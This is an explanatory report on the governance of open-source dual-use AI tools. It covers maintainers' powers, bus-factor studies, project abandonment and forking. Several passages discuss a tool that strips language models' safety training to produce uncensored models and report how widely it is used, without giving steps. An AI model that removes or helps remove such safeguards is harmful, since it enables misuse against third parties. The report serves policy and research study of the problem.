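# Single maintainers and the governance of open dual-use AI tools

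## What does the maintainer of an open-source AI tool control?

Open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share. Its developers usually keep the code and a history of every change in an online repository, most often on GitHub. Each project has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes to the software and publish its releases. Large projects divide this work among dozens of people, sometimes under a foundation. Many of the tools people use to run, alter or combine AI models have one or two maintainers.

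Some of these tools are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. Film-makers use face-swapping software, but so do people who make sexual images of women without their consent. Other tools remove a language model's safety training so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and both security testers and malware writers use the resulting models. Suppose one developer runs such a tool and thousands of people use it, some of them to do harm. Would influencing that developer through persuasion, money or law change anything?

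A tool that one developer published on GitHub is already widely used to make uncensored AI models. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and an uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it stops refusing requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, found that people published about 89 new uncensored models a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after the tool came into use. By the first quarter of 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new uncensored models. These counts are rough, because 10a Labs sorted the models with a single pass of an AI classifier and did not check the results by hand. Even exact counts would measure only how much people used the tool. They would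 not show how much misuse still depends on the developer's next decision, because the version already published will keep working.

### Powers over the official version

A maintainer's basic power is to decide which changes go into the main version of the code, though anyone can propose one. *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages* (2024) gives the example of Linus Torvalds, who alone controls which code enters the Linux kernel, and treats people with this right as more powerful than those who can only change their own copies.

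Few projects write down what a maintainer controls. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects and found a governance file with usable content in only 54. They looked only for files with "governance" in the name, so they missed projects that keep their rules elsewhere. In the 54, the title "maintainer" often covered several jobs: reviewing code, publishing releases, sorting bug reports, helping newcomers and setting the project's direction. Oliveira and colleagues call this the "Maintainer Paradox" because the documents centralise power in the people whose job is to distribute it. These projects are organised enough to have written rules. In a project with one maintainer, authority mostly depends on who holds the passwords.

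The passwords matter because many users never look at the repository. They install the software by name from a package registry, such as PyPI for the programming language Python, and receive whatever the project last published there. PyPI's *Common questions* lists two roles for collaborators. A "maintainer" in PyPI's narrower sense can only upload releases. An "owner" can also delete releases or the whole project and add other people, and only an owner can appoint another owner. Owners can also create tokens, which are long passwords that let a program upload releases without a person logging in. A single token can cover every project on an account. Anyone who holds the account or the token can publish under the project's name. GitHub likewise gives each user "ultimate administrative control" over a personal account and makes the user responsible for its security.

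A maintainer also chooses the defaults, which determine what the software does when the user changes nothing. In the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found running on uncensored models, 43% of the instruction files mentioned Ollama, a registry of ready-to-run models, and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. This evidence is about a registry, not a tool, but it suggests that developers take what is easiest to install. A filter that is on by default would stop users who do not know how to remove it or do not bother to. A written rule alone does much less. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes a popular face-swapping project that has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier against making it.

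Finally, a maintainer can stop maintaining the project. The mildest way is to archive the repository on GitHub, which makes the code, bug reports and releases read-only for everyone, though other people can still copy the project and the owner can reverse the decision (GitHub, *Archiving repositories*). Archiving a project on PyPI similarly blocks new uploads but still lets people install it (PyPI, 2025). Deleting a project from PyPI is permanent. Nobody can install it from there any longer, and a stranger can register the freed name and publish something else under it. Only the registry can block installation while keeping the name reserved, as PyPI does when it "quarantines" a project it considers unsafe (PyPI, 2025).

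### What a maintainer cannot take back

All these powers apply to the official version and what happens to it next, not to copies that other people already have or the rights that came with those copies.

Users' rights to the code come from its licence. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source licences, says an author cannot stop "evil people" from using a program, because an open-source licence may not discriminate between persons or purposes. It also says recipients have a perpetual right to fork the code, which means to copy it and develop the copy separately. The widely used *Apache License 2.0*, as published by SPDX, describes its grant as "irrevocable". A maintainer who owns all the code can publish the next version under stricter terms, but people who have the old version keep it on the old terms.

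Some licences forbid particular uses, but they are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that contributors cannot know in advance everything they will want to prohibit. Enforcing a prohibition is harder still. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A developer working alone has far fewer lawyers than Meta to enforce a licence.

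Anyone who makes a GitHub repository public agrees that other users may fork it, and those forks remain if the original is deleted. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, the oldest active public fork then becomes the new root for the other forks. Making the repository private has much the same effect. GitHub therefore creates a successor automatically, before anyone has agreed to maintain it.

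The main burden of forking a project is maintaining the new version. *Code forking in open-source software* (2010) includes interviews with the leaders of DrProject, a fork of the project-management program Trac. They did not consider moving the code out of Trac's repository a major burden, but they minded losing Trac's community of developers, and two of them had to take on the leadership and upkeep of the new project. This is one small case, but anyone who continues an abandoned tool would face the same burdens. The replacement delay is the time between a maintainer stopping work and an equally good substitute becoming available. It is zero if a rival tool of the same quality already exists.

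Model weights, the trained parameters, are even harder to withdraw than code, since a finished model needs little upkeep. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible, but adds that removing a model from GitHub or Hugging Face creates a significant barrier for many casual misusers, even though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

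Developers of misusable tools often stress what they cannot control. One developer of a deepfake tool told a researcher, "I cannot stop people [from] using my software" (*Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil*, Stack Overflow, 2022). That is true of copies already made, but a maintainer still decides whether to publish another release and what its defaults are.

### The layers between developer and user

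A maintainer's decision also reaches a person who means harm only through several layers, each controlled by different people.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained parameters of the original model | The company or laboratory that released it |
| Tool | Software that alters, combines or runs models | The maintainer |
| Repackaged copy | An altered model in a form that runs on ordinary computers | A redistributor, meaning an account that repackages other people's models |
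| Host or registry | GitHub, Hugging Face, Ollama, PyPI | The organisation that runs the service |
| Application | The chatbot, website or program that the end user sees | Its developer |
| Payment | Card networks and processors through which a service charges customers | Firms such as Visa and Mastercard |

Not every act of misuse passes through all six. Someone who runs an altered model at home may need no application and pay nothing. A person who uses a website that makes sexual images from photographs may never have heard of the tool it runs on.

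10a Labs has measured how much the production of uncensored language models overlaps with their redistribution. It found 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, and only 24% of the producers did both. Other people's accounts held roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Neither the producer nor the maintainer of the tool that the producer used can remove such copies. Most producers (61%) published a single model, whereas three redistributors made 52% of the copies. 10a Labs concludes that redistribution is the "narrowest point" in the supply chain. The figures cover only Hugging Face and public GitHub projects, so counting copies on other sites or private disks would make the supply larger and perhaps less concentrated.

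The chain for sexual images is more commercial. Ding and Suresh count more than 200 services that let people without technical skill make such images, built on a handful of open-source projects. GitHub hosts the code, Google lists the services in its search results, and Visa and Mastercard process the payments. Ding and Suresh warn that when a host takes down one repository, new ones can appear just as quickly. This is plausible, but they do not measure how quickly replacements appear or whether they work as well, and the value of a takedown depends on both.

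Hosts can also overrule a maintainer. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how GitHub disabled one deepfake project for breaking the site's acceptable-use policy while another well-known one stayed online.

### Two views of concentration

If a tool depends so heavily on one person, one reading is that this makes it easier to govern. Regulators cannot talk to ten thousand anonymous users, but they can talk to one developer, who can then add a safeguard, refuse a feature or stop work. 10a Labs makes this argument about redistributors, saying that action against a few of them would affect more of the supply than the same action against producers.

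On the second reading, concentration makes a project more vulnerable to failure and attack. A maintainer can fall ill, burn out or lose interest, and Oliveira and colleagues see their findings as support for existing worries about bottlenecks and burnout. An attacker who takes over the one account that publishes releases can send malicious code to everybody who trusts the project. Researchers can estimate how many projects are this exposed by measuring the "bus factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project without people who know most of its code.

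A maintainer could be a serious security weak point while giving regulators almost no control over misuse, and the two claims need different evidence. An attacker needs to control the official version only until users install one bad release, which perhaps takes a few hours. A regulator who wants to reduce misuse needs users to go months without a good substitute.

### A yardstick for control

The first view needs a number, or at least a way to see which numbers matter. For a given period, such as a year:

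**Share of misuse prevented = share of misuse that depends on the maintainer's further work × chance that the maintainer acts × (replacement delay ÷ length of the period)**

The last factor cannot exceed 1, since a delay longer than the period cannot prevent more than the whole period's misuse.

The first term is the share of the misuse that would not happen if the maintainer stopped and nobody took over. It excludes everything people can do with versions and models they already have. For a tool that users download once, it may start near zero and rise as new models appear that the old version cannot handle. For a service that runs on the maintainer's own servers, it is close to 1 from the first day. The second term is the probability that the maintainer does what is asked, for whatever reason. If the request is for a safeguard rather than a complete stop, the first term should count only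 the misuse that the safeguard would block. The third term is the replacement delay as a fraction of the period. If volunteers can replace a tool in a week, the third term for a year is about 0.02, so the maintainer can prevent only about 2% of the misuse, even if all of it depends on the tool and the maintainer is certain to agree.

This measure subtracts what would have happened anyway. So does what Bengio and colleagues call "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

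The formula assumes that misuse is spread evenly over the period, which is often wrong. When misuse is growing, less of it happens in the first weeks, which are the weeks the delay covers. Old copies also work best in those weeks. Both effects make the formula overestimate how much misuse the intervention prevents. The formula also overestimates this by counting substitutes only once they are as good as the original, because some misusers will settle for something worse long before that. How many do so probably depends on how many are casual users, whom a small obstacle deters, and how many are motivated enough to look for another copy.

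The formula does not include harm caused by the intervention itself. A tool without a maintainer gets no security fixes, though people may keep installing it for years. If a maintainer deletes a project under pressure, an impostor may be able to take its name, and whoever takes over a fork may care less about safeguards than the original maintainer did.

The formula also leaves out legitimate users. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. About a sixth of all the applications were cybersecurity tools, and another sixth processed documents. Bengio and colleagues list the benefits of models that people can alter and run themselves, including versions for minority languages and the option of keeping sensitive data on their own machines. Any estimate of misuse prevented has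 to be compared with an estimate of the benefits legitimate users would lose, which may be larger.

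## How many projects depend on one or two people?

A regulator can act through a single developer, and an attacker can exploit one, only where a project depends on that person. Researchers have measured this dependence in two ways. Some identify who wrote the code, because those people probably understand it best and would be hardest to replace. Others count the accounts that can publish a new version, which matters more to an attacker. The two measures can disagree about whether a project is fragile.

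### Computing the bus factor

The worry is older than the measurement. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a mock announcement of the death of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, on the language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was that it depended on van Rossum. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, retell the episode and then set out a way of computing the bus factor that several later studies have adopted. It works from a project's commits, the recorded changes to its code:

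1. Discard files that the project's own developers did not write, such as copies of other people's libraries, along with documentation and images.
2. Merge names that seem to belong to the same person.
3. Score each developer's authorship of each file, and decide from the scores who counts as an author of it.
4. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeat until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the bus factor.

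The score in step 3 is:

**Score = 3.293 + 1.098 × (1 if the developer created the file, otherwise 0) + 0.164 × (the developer's changes) − 0.321 × ln(1 + everyone else's changes)**

The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so a file can have several authors.

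Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it five times. Ana scores about 5.46 and Ben about 3.34. Ben's score is 61% of Ana's, so Ana is the sole author. If Ana makes no more changes, Ben becomes a second author with his ninth change, and Ana remains an author until Ben has made 26. A file's creator can therefore still count as an author long after someone else has taken over the work.

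Now suppose their project has ten files and four developers:

| Developer | Files of which they are an author | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 55% |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20% |
| Cem | 8, 9 | 15% |
| Dia | 10 | 10% |

The procedure removes Ana first because she is an author of the most files. Files 1 to 4 then have no author, but the other six do, so the count continues. Removing Ben next leaves files 5, 6 and 7 without an author. Only three of the ten files still have one, so the bus factor is 2. Because the procedure always removes the author with the most files and does not try every combination, it can slightly overestimate the smallest number of departures that would leave most files without an author.

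Other researchers use commits instead of files. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, defines the bus factor as the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. Ana made 55% of the commits in the invented project, so its bus factor is 1. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) uses a threshold of 80%, which gives a bus factor of 3 because Ana and Ben together made only 75%. The same project can therefore have a bus factor of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the study, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the definitions match.

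The file-based method has the best record so far. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of several algorithms on 35 open-source projects, in which the file-based method did slightly better than the next best. All the algorithms did worse on projects with many key developers, but that matters little here because the projects of interest have few.

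### Who writes the code

In a 2016 study, Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects. They took the hundred projects with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") in each of six programming languages, then dropped those in the lowest quarter by number of developers, commits or files. Of the 133 that remained after further checks, 45 (34%) had a bus factor of 1 and 42 (31%) had a bus factor of 2. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

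The estimate can change greatly depending on which files it includes. For Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, it was 250 people when it included the thousands of installation recipes that outsiders contribute, and 2 when it left them out.

To check their estimates, Avelino and colleagues posted questions on the GitHub pages of 114 of the projects and received usable answers about 62. Developers of 49 projects agreed, at least partly, that the method had identified the main developers. Developers of 30 agreed, at least partly, that losing those people would put the project in trouble, while developers of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. The answers about losing developers are forecasts by people with a stake in the project's reputation, and the record of what happened after real departures is better evidence.

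Three years later, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) applied the same algorithm to a larger sample of 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found more dependence. Of these, 57% had a bus factor of 1, 25% had a bus factor of 2, and fewer than 6% scored above 5. The rise from 34% to 57% is probably due to the choice of projects rather than open source becoming more fragile, because the later sample included less popular projects and did not drop the smaller ones. However, it left out projects with less than two years of history, which would exclude many AI tools.

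Mockus studied 189.9 million projects without filtering by popularity. Of these, 96.5% had a bus factor of 1 by the half-of-commits definition, and 84% had only ever had one developer. Many of the projects are presumably personal experiments or coursework, so the 96.5% is weak evidence about software that other people rely on.

Developers often commit under several names or email addresses, so software that treats each one as a separate person can mistake a single developer for a team. When Mockus merged these identities, the number of projects that appeared to have a bus factor of 2 or more fell from 18.7 million to 6.7 million. Against a test set labelled by hand, 88% of the merged pairs were correct, and the method found 70% of the pairs it should have found. Wrong merges make the bus factor too low, and missed merges make it too high. Studies that merge names more crudely, or not at all,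 probably make projects look somewhat safer than they are.

Work on software that many others build on is less concentrated, but still falls to few people. In 2022 the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Lab for Innovation Science published a census of widely used open-source libraries. In one of its datasets, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages, an average of fewer than three per package. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* found the same pattern three years later among projects important to the wider ecosystem. Its 80% rule tends to give higher bus factors, yet the typical one was still low. A few were very large, such as 212 for the image library gdk-pixbuf.

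### Who can publish it

None of these figures shows how many people can release a new version. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, the right to publish is separate from the right to change the code on GitHub. The people who can publish a package may not include its main author, and may include someone who wrote none of its code. Even a project with hundreds of contributors can have one person who uploads every release.

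*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) counted publishing rights instead of commits. Its data end in April 2018, when npm had 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, meaning people or accounts with the right to publish packages. Packages averaged 1.35 maintainers over their lifetimes, and the 5,000 most popular averaged 2.83.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured each maintainer's reach, which they defined as the number of packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on anything that maintainer can publish. Indirect dependence is common because packages often need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, and those need others in turn. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. The researchers then added accounts one by one, each time choosing the account that reached the most new packages, and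 found that 20 accounts were enough to reach more than half of npm. Anyone installing an average package was trusting about 40 maintainers.

These figures are more than eight years old, and they measure exposure, not the damage an attack would do on the first day. Developers can keep their software on particular versions of the packages it needs, so a bad release does not reach them until they update. Even so, the number of maintainers on one package is only part of the risk, because a package with ten maintainers may depend on another that has one.

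Newer counts suggest that one-person packages are still normal. In a post for Open Source Security (2025), Josh Bressers used ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer, and the catalogue had no information for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known number of maintainers depend on one person. Bressers also found that about half of the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month had one maintainer. Only at a billion downloads were single maintainers rare, with one such package and nine that had several maintainers.

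The same people often look after several packages. Bressers counts more than 4 million one-person npm packages but only about 900,000 maintainers, an average of more than four packages each. Looking at any one project therefore understates how much work its maintainer has.

However, an account does not always represent one person. Zimmermann and colleagues found that "types", one of the npm accounts with the most packages, was probably shared by several Microsoft developers. In Mockus's raw commit data, the busiest "developer", with 114.7 million commits, was Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to other software. Neither case makes a project safe. A shared account lets more people do the work, but it also gives more people the password.

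### Where AI software stands

Researchers have published much less about AI software. The few available bus factors come from *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025), which covers 24 of the most-starred projects on GitHub. Two are AI projects. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks in many steps, had a bus factor of 6. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that Google created, had 149.

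These numbers can't be compared directly with the less reassuring ones from 2016, because the method had changed. Cury and Avelino replaced the authorship score with one that also accounts for how many lines a developer added, how long ago they last worked on the file and how large the file is. The web framework Rails scored 9 in the 2016 study and 455 in theirs, and Linux went from 57 to 604. Most of that increase must come from the method, since Rails can hardly have gained more than 400 indispensable developers in nine years. AutoGPT's position well below the median of 17 is therefore more informative than its score of 6.

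*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI projects, counts contributors but does not compute a bus factor. It covers 15 open-source frameworks for building AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. The frameworks had between 145 and 5,362 contributors, with a median of 618. These numbers are large by npm standards, but they include anyone who has ever proposed or made a change to the code, so they can be misleading. AutoGPT had 1,716 contributors in the study, but by Cury and Avelino's method, losing six people would leave most of its files without an expert.

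Zhang and colleagues followed people who made their first contribution within 180 days of a framework's creation and found that, on average, more than half never contributed again. For AutoGPT, only about 30% returned within 30 days and fewer than 35% within a year.

Company employees do much of the work on some of these frameworks. Of the early contributors to Microsoft's Agent Framework, 58% showed signs of working for Microsoft, as did 42% of those on Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft project. Across the 15 frameworks, an organisation's own people made up an average of 15% of early contributors. The two Microsoft frameworks also kept their early contributors best, at 69% within 150 days and 68% within a year, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to managed teams. LangChain, the largest framework, kept about 45% of its 569 early contributors, though only about eight of them had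 visible links to the company behind it. Many probably came back because their own products used LangChain.

A company team protects a project against the loss of one employee, but the project still depends on the employer's decisions. In October 2025 Microsoft previewed Agent Framework, which combines its Semantic Kernel and AutoGen frameworks. Zhang and colleagues think the change is likely to draw contributors away from Semantic Kernel. A bus factor computed from commits would treat all the Microsoft engineers on a project as independent, although one manager could reassign them on the same day. If a government wants safeguards on such a project, the company is the obvious party to negotiate with, and it has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

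The 15 frameworks are a poor guide to the tools most open to misuse. Zhang and colleagues chose prominent projects that were still visible in early 2026, all of them published under an organisation's name. There seem to be no published bus factors for three kinds of software that matter more here: inference engines, which run trained models; graphical programs for generating images on one's own computer; and tools that train or alter models. Nor is there one for the leading tool for making uncensored models. The nearest data concern the models themselves. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tracked Hugging Face downloads by account and found a growing layer of redistributors, but an account's downloads don't measure how many people maintain a tool.

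Filling the gap would take some care but not much money, since the 2016 algorithm is public and most of the tools keep their full history on GitHub. Choosing the sample would be harder. The older studies picked projects by their stars, which are a doubtful measure of how much AI software is used. Zhang and colleagues flagged 27.7% of Langflow's stars and 16.8% of AutoGPT's as anomalous because the accounts or the timing looked unusual. Some of those stars may reflect ordinary enthusiasm during a wave of publicity. A sample of tools with many downloads, or of tools that appear in abuse reports, would suit the question better.

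AI has also made authorship a less reliable sign of knowledge, because developers who paste in code from a chatbot become its authors in the commit record without necessarily understanding it. Cury and Avelino looked at files that contained links to ChatGPT conversations and found that developers had copied, on average, 39% of the generated code exactly. They then simulated the effect on their 24 projects by removing 39% of the lines developers had added to some files, varying the share of files affected from 10% to 50%. Of 120 recalculated bus factors, 86 fell, by a median of two developers, and one rose. AutoGPT's did not change.

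The simulation is rough because people who leave a link to the conversation in their code are unlikely to be typical, and because 39% is the share of ChatGPT's code that they used, not the share of their files that ChatGPT wrote. Coding agents that write whole changes would weaken the link between authorship and knowledge of the code much more. But they may also help newcomers understand the code, which would make the original author easier to replace. Commit data cannot show which effect is larger.

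### When a low bus factor is harmless

A low bus factor matters less for software that needs little future work. Several developers told Avelino and colleagues that losing the author of a very stable file would not worry them, since nobody was likely to need that author again. One developer of the programming language Clojure said that even the original author has to approach old code "with essentially fresh eyes". A finished tool of a few hundred lines may always have a bus factor of 1, but any competent programmer could learn it in a day.

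A project with a budget and a bus factor of 2 may recover from departures faster than a project with five volunteers, because it can pay somebody to learn the code. A developer of IPython, a widely used Python tool, said that if its four main authors left, "the project would hire some more people".

Estimates can also err in the other direction, because commits don't capture everything people know. Jabrayilzade and colleagues describe a senior engineer who writes almost no code but reviews everybody else's and attends the meetings. An algorithm based only on commits would classify this person as dispensable. In the 35-project comparison they cite, a third of the projects had key developers who contributed mainly in ways that commits do not record. When Jabrayilzade and colleagues added data on reviews and meetings for 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, the estimates came slightly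 closer to what the engineers reported. Small open-source tools seldom have such records, though commits also leave out less when a project has only one or two developers.

A low bus factor is harmless once software is finished, but AI tools are less likely than most software to reach that point, because new models keep appearing that an old version may not handle. How much it matters to lose a tool's only author then depends on how long replacement takes. The bus factor does not measure this, because it counts only the people who know the code today.

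## What happens when a project's main developers leave?

A bus factor is a forecast, so researchers study the histories of projects whose main developers left to find out what happened next and whether anyone took over.

### How often everyone who knows the code leaves

In 2019, Avelino and colleagues studied what happens when a project's main developers leave, using the 1,932 popular GitHub projects in which they had found mostly low bus factors. For each year of a project's life, they identified its core developers, the people the bus factor counts. They counted a developer as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit, and a project as abandoned once all its core developers had left. They counted an abandoned project as revived if someone new later did enough of the work to become a core developer.

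The one-year limit is a compromise. Avelino and colleagues tried five limits between three months and two years. With the one-year limit, 82% of core developers never took a break long enough to count as a departure, and the other 18% did, but later came back.

By this definition, 315 projects (16%) lost all their core developers at least once. About two thirds of these losses were in projects with a bus factor of 1, and 59% came in the first two years of development. New core developers revived 128 of the 315 projects (41%). The other 187 received a median of 126 further commits, but from minor contributors who never learned most of the code.

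The 16% is probably too low. Avelino and colleagues left out projects that their owners had labelled as unmaintained. Their rule also counts a departure only if somebody else keeps working on the project. If a project's only developer stops and nobody touches the code again, that developer's last commit is also the project's latest, so the rule misses the departure.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 mostly smaller projects and got a very different figure. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had found a new core developer. In their full title, they call it a myth that such losses are a critical issue, but their results don't support that, since the losses were common and usually permanent.

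| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932, from the 500 with the most stars in each of six language groups | 36,464 with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| When a developer has left | Last commit at least a year before the project's latest commit | No commits for at least a year |
| Projects that lost all core developers | 16% | 90% |
| Of these, revived | 41% | 27% |
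| Revived projects, compared with the rest | Younger, with fewer commits and developers | Older, with more commits and contributors |

Much of the gap between 16% and 90% probably comes from the second row. Under the rule Nourry and colleagues describe, a project counts as abandoned if all work stops, even if it was finished. Their projects also had longer to lose people, because the list dates from January 2020 and the analysis from 2024. Less popular projects also have fewer users who might start contributing before the founder leaves.

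The two teams also disagree about age. Avelino and colleagues found that revived projects were typically three years old when their developers left, compared with four for the rest, and suspect that some of the older ones were complete. Nourry and colleagues found that older projects did better, perhaps because they had gained users who would keep them going. They report only that the differences are statistically significant, but with so many projects even a tiny difference would be. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will take over a particular tool.

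An abandoned project is not always a loss to its users. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) reports 154 explanations from developers whose popular projects had stopped. Thirty said that a stronger competitor had appeared, which meant a replacement was already available. Another 30 said they had lost interest, 27 had no time, 17 considered the work finished, and only two mentioned legal problems.

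### Who takes over, and how long it takes

In 86% of the projects that Avelino and colleagues saw revived after the main developers left, a single new core developer was enough. In 52% of all the revived projects, everyone who took over had contributed before the departure. In 41% they were all newcomers, and the remaining 7% had both.

Of the revivals, 64% came within a year of the departure and 23% in the second year. Since 41% of abandoned projects were revived, about a quarter of all abandoned projects had a new core developer within a year. This figure makes replacement look slower than it is, for two reasons. A successor may have fixed bugs for months before writing enough code for the algorithm to count them as a core developer. Avelino and colleagues also looked only at the original repository, so they counted a project that continued under another name as dead.

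They then wrote to the new core developers and received 33 answers. The most common motive, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. Some used it in their own products or relied on it at work. A third wanted to contribute to open source, and 16% wanted to keep the project from dying. Only 13% mentioned being paid.

The most common obstacle was lack of time (26%), followed by lack of access to the main repository (19%), which only an existing maintainer can grant. Four respondents said they met no obstacles. The survey covered only people who succeeded, so it misses anyone who gave up because the owner never answered. Friendly and active owners or members had helped, according to 41%, so a departing maintainer can do a lot to shorten the delay, though one who leaves angrily or under pressure can lengthen it by refusing to hand over access.

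*Beyond the Grave* (2026) covers about 750 scientific software projects that had become inactive. Only 27.9% recovered and stayed active, while 31.6% recovered and then declined again. Another 11.5% only appeared to recover, because the new activity came entirely from bots or was a single burst of five commits or fewer. In most of the projects that came back, the same contributors who had stopped working returned. The median pause was three months for projects that recovered and stayed active, and nine months for those that never recovered. A few months without activity from a maintainer is therefore weak evidence that they have left.

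### Are tools that make AI safer abandoned more often?

Much AI software starts in universities, where people leave at predictable times. An AI engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had relied on a tool for labelling training data until its developer graduated and nobody else maintained it. Tools for testing AI systems may be especially likely to lose their maintainers this way.

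*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools that test whether a model still works when somebody tampers with its inputs or conditions change. More than three quarters came from academia. As of 21 January 2026, one repository was archived and 22 of the other 27 were inactive, meaning they had no commit on the main version for 180 days.

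Counting inactive tools on one day says little about how long tools last, because some are much younger than others. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore used a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics that estimates what share of a group "survives" to each age, including members whose end nobody has seen yet. Each tool's clock starts at its first commit and stops 180 days after its last. Tools that are still active count for as long as researchers have observed them and then drop out of the calculation without counting as failures. Each time a tool becomes inactive, the estimate changes as follows:

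**New share still active = previous share × (1 − tools becoming inactive at this age ÷ tools still under observation at this age)**

Suppose there are ten tools. One becomes inactive at the age of one, which leaves 90%. Three others are still active but only 18 months old, so they drop out of the calculation. Of the remaining six, two become inactive at the age of two. The estimated share still active after age two is 0.9 × (1 − 2/6), or 60%. Counting seven active tools out of ten would give 70%, because that counts the three young tools as if they will last.

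For the 27 robustness tools, the estimated median time to inactivity was 3.39 years. About 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five. Owotogbe and colleagues also report a median of 2.89 years. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter figure probably measures time only up to the last commit. With only 27 tools, the estimates for later years depend on a handful of projects.

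An inactive project can still be useful. CleverHans, a library for testing models by attacking them, was inactive by this rule but has more than 6,400 stars. However, robustness tools, like other AI tools, have to keep up with changes in the software around them, and they also have to cover new kinds of attack.

In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 61 tools for detecting or reducing bias in AI systems. About 63% were inactive and 32% active, and 53% became inactive within their first three years. Tools from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable. Mim and colleagues used a trained classifier to identify inactive projects, so their 63% isn't directly comparable with the robustness figure.

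Neither team compared its tools with popular software, but a rough comparison is possible. Of the 28 robustness tools, 17 (61%) had received no commits for more than a year (none since 2024). Coelho and Valente found the same in 13% of GitHub's 5,000 most popular repositories in 2016. Popularity explains some of this gap but perhaps not all of it, since four of the six robustness tools with more than 2,000 stars had also received no commits for more than a year. Six tools is a very small sample, and the academic origin of most of them could matter more than their purpose.

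Demand plausibly matters because most people who rescue a project are its users. A researcher may run a robustness tool for one paper and never need it again, whereas someone who makes images every day notices at once when their software stops working with a new model. If demand does matter in this way, it would be easier to find new maintainers for popular tools that people misuse than for tools that test for harm.

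For a proper test, researchers would match each safety tool with a general-purpose AI tool of the same age, bus factor, number of downloads and type of owner. They would then compare the two groups' survival curves, using the same definition of inactivity for both. They would also need to check whether each inactive tool still runs with current models and whether a fork or rival now does its job. Without that last check, a field that has moved on to better tools would look the same as an abandoned one.

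### Forks as a safety valve

When nobody can or will take over a repository, the open-source licence allows anyone to continue the work elsewhere. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) distinguish social forks, in which a developer copies a project to work on a change, often to offer it back to the original, from hard forks, in which the copy is developed as a separate project. GitHub records both in the same way. Of the 47 million forks on GitHub in 2019, the vast majority showed no activity after the copying.

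To find the hard forks, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs such as a new name, at least 100 of the fork's own commits, more than a year of work, or several proposed changes from outsiders. They then removed forks that had fewer than three stars or had sent much of their work back to the original project. This left 15,306 hard forks, and a manual check of 300 suggested that about 95% were genuine.

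| Original project when forked | What happened | Hard forks |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Fork stayed active for more than two quarters | 632 |
| Inactive | Fork did not | 420 |
| Active | Both still active | 723 |
| Active | Fork outlived the original | 7,280 |
| Active | Fork did not outlive the original | 6,251 |

About 60% of the forks of inactive projects stayed active for more than two quarters, which is a low bar. Zhou and colleagues' filters had already removed most copies that never got going, so the success rate among all attempts must be lower. The filters also removed some smooth successions. If an organisation forked a personal project just after work on it stopped, Zhou and colleagues treated the fork as a transfer of ownership and excluded it.

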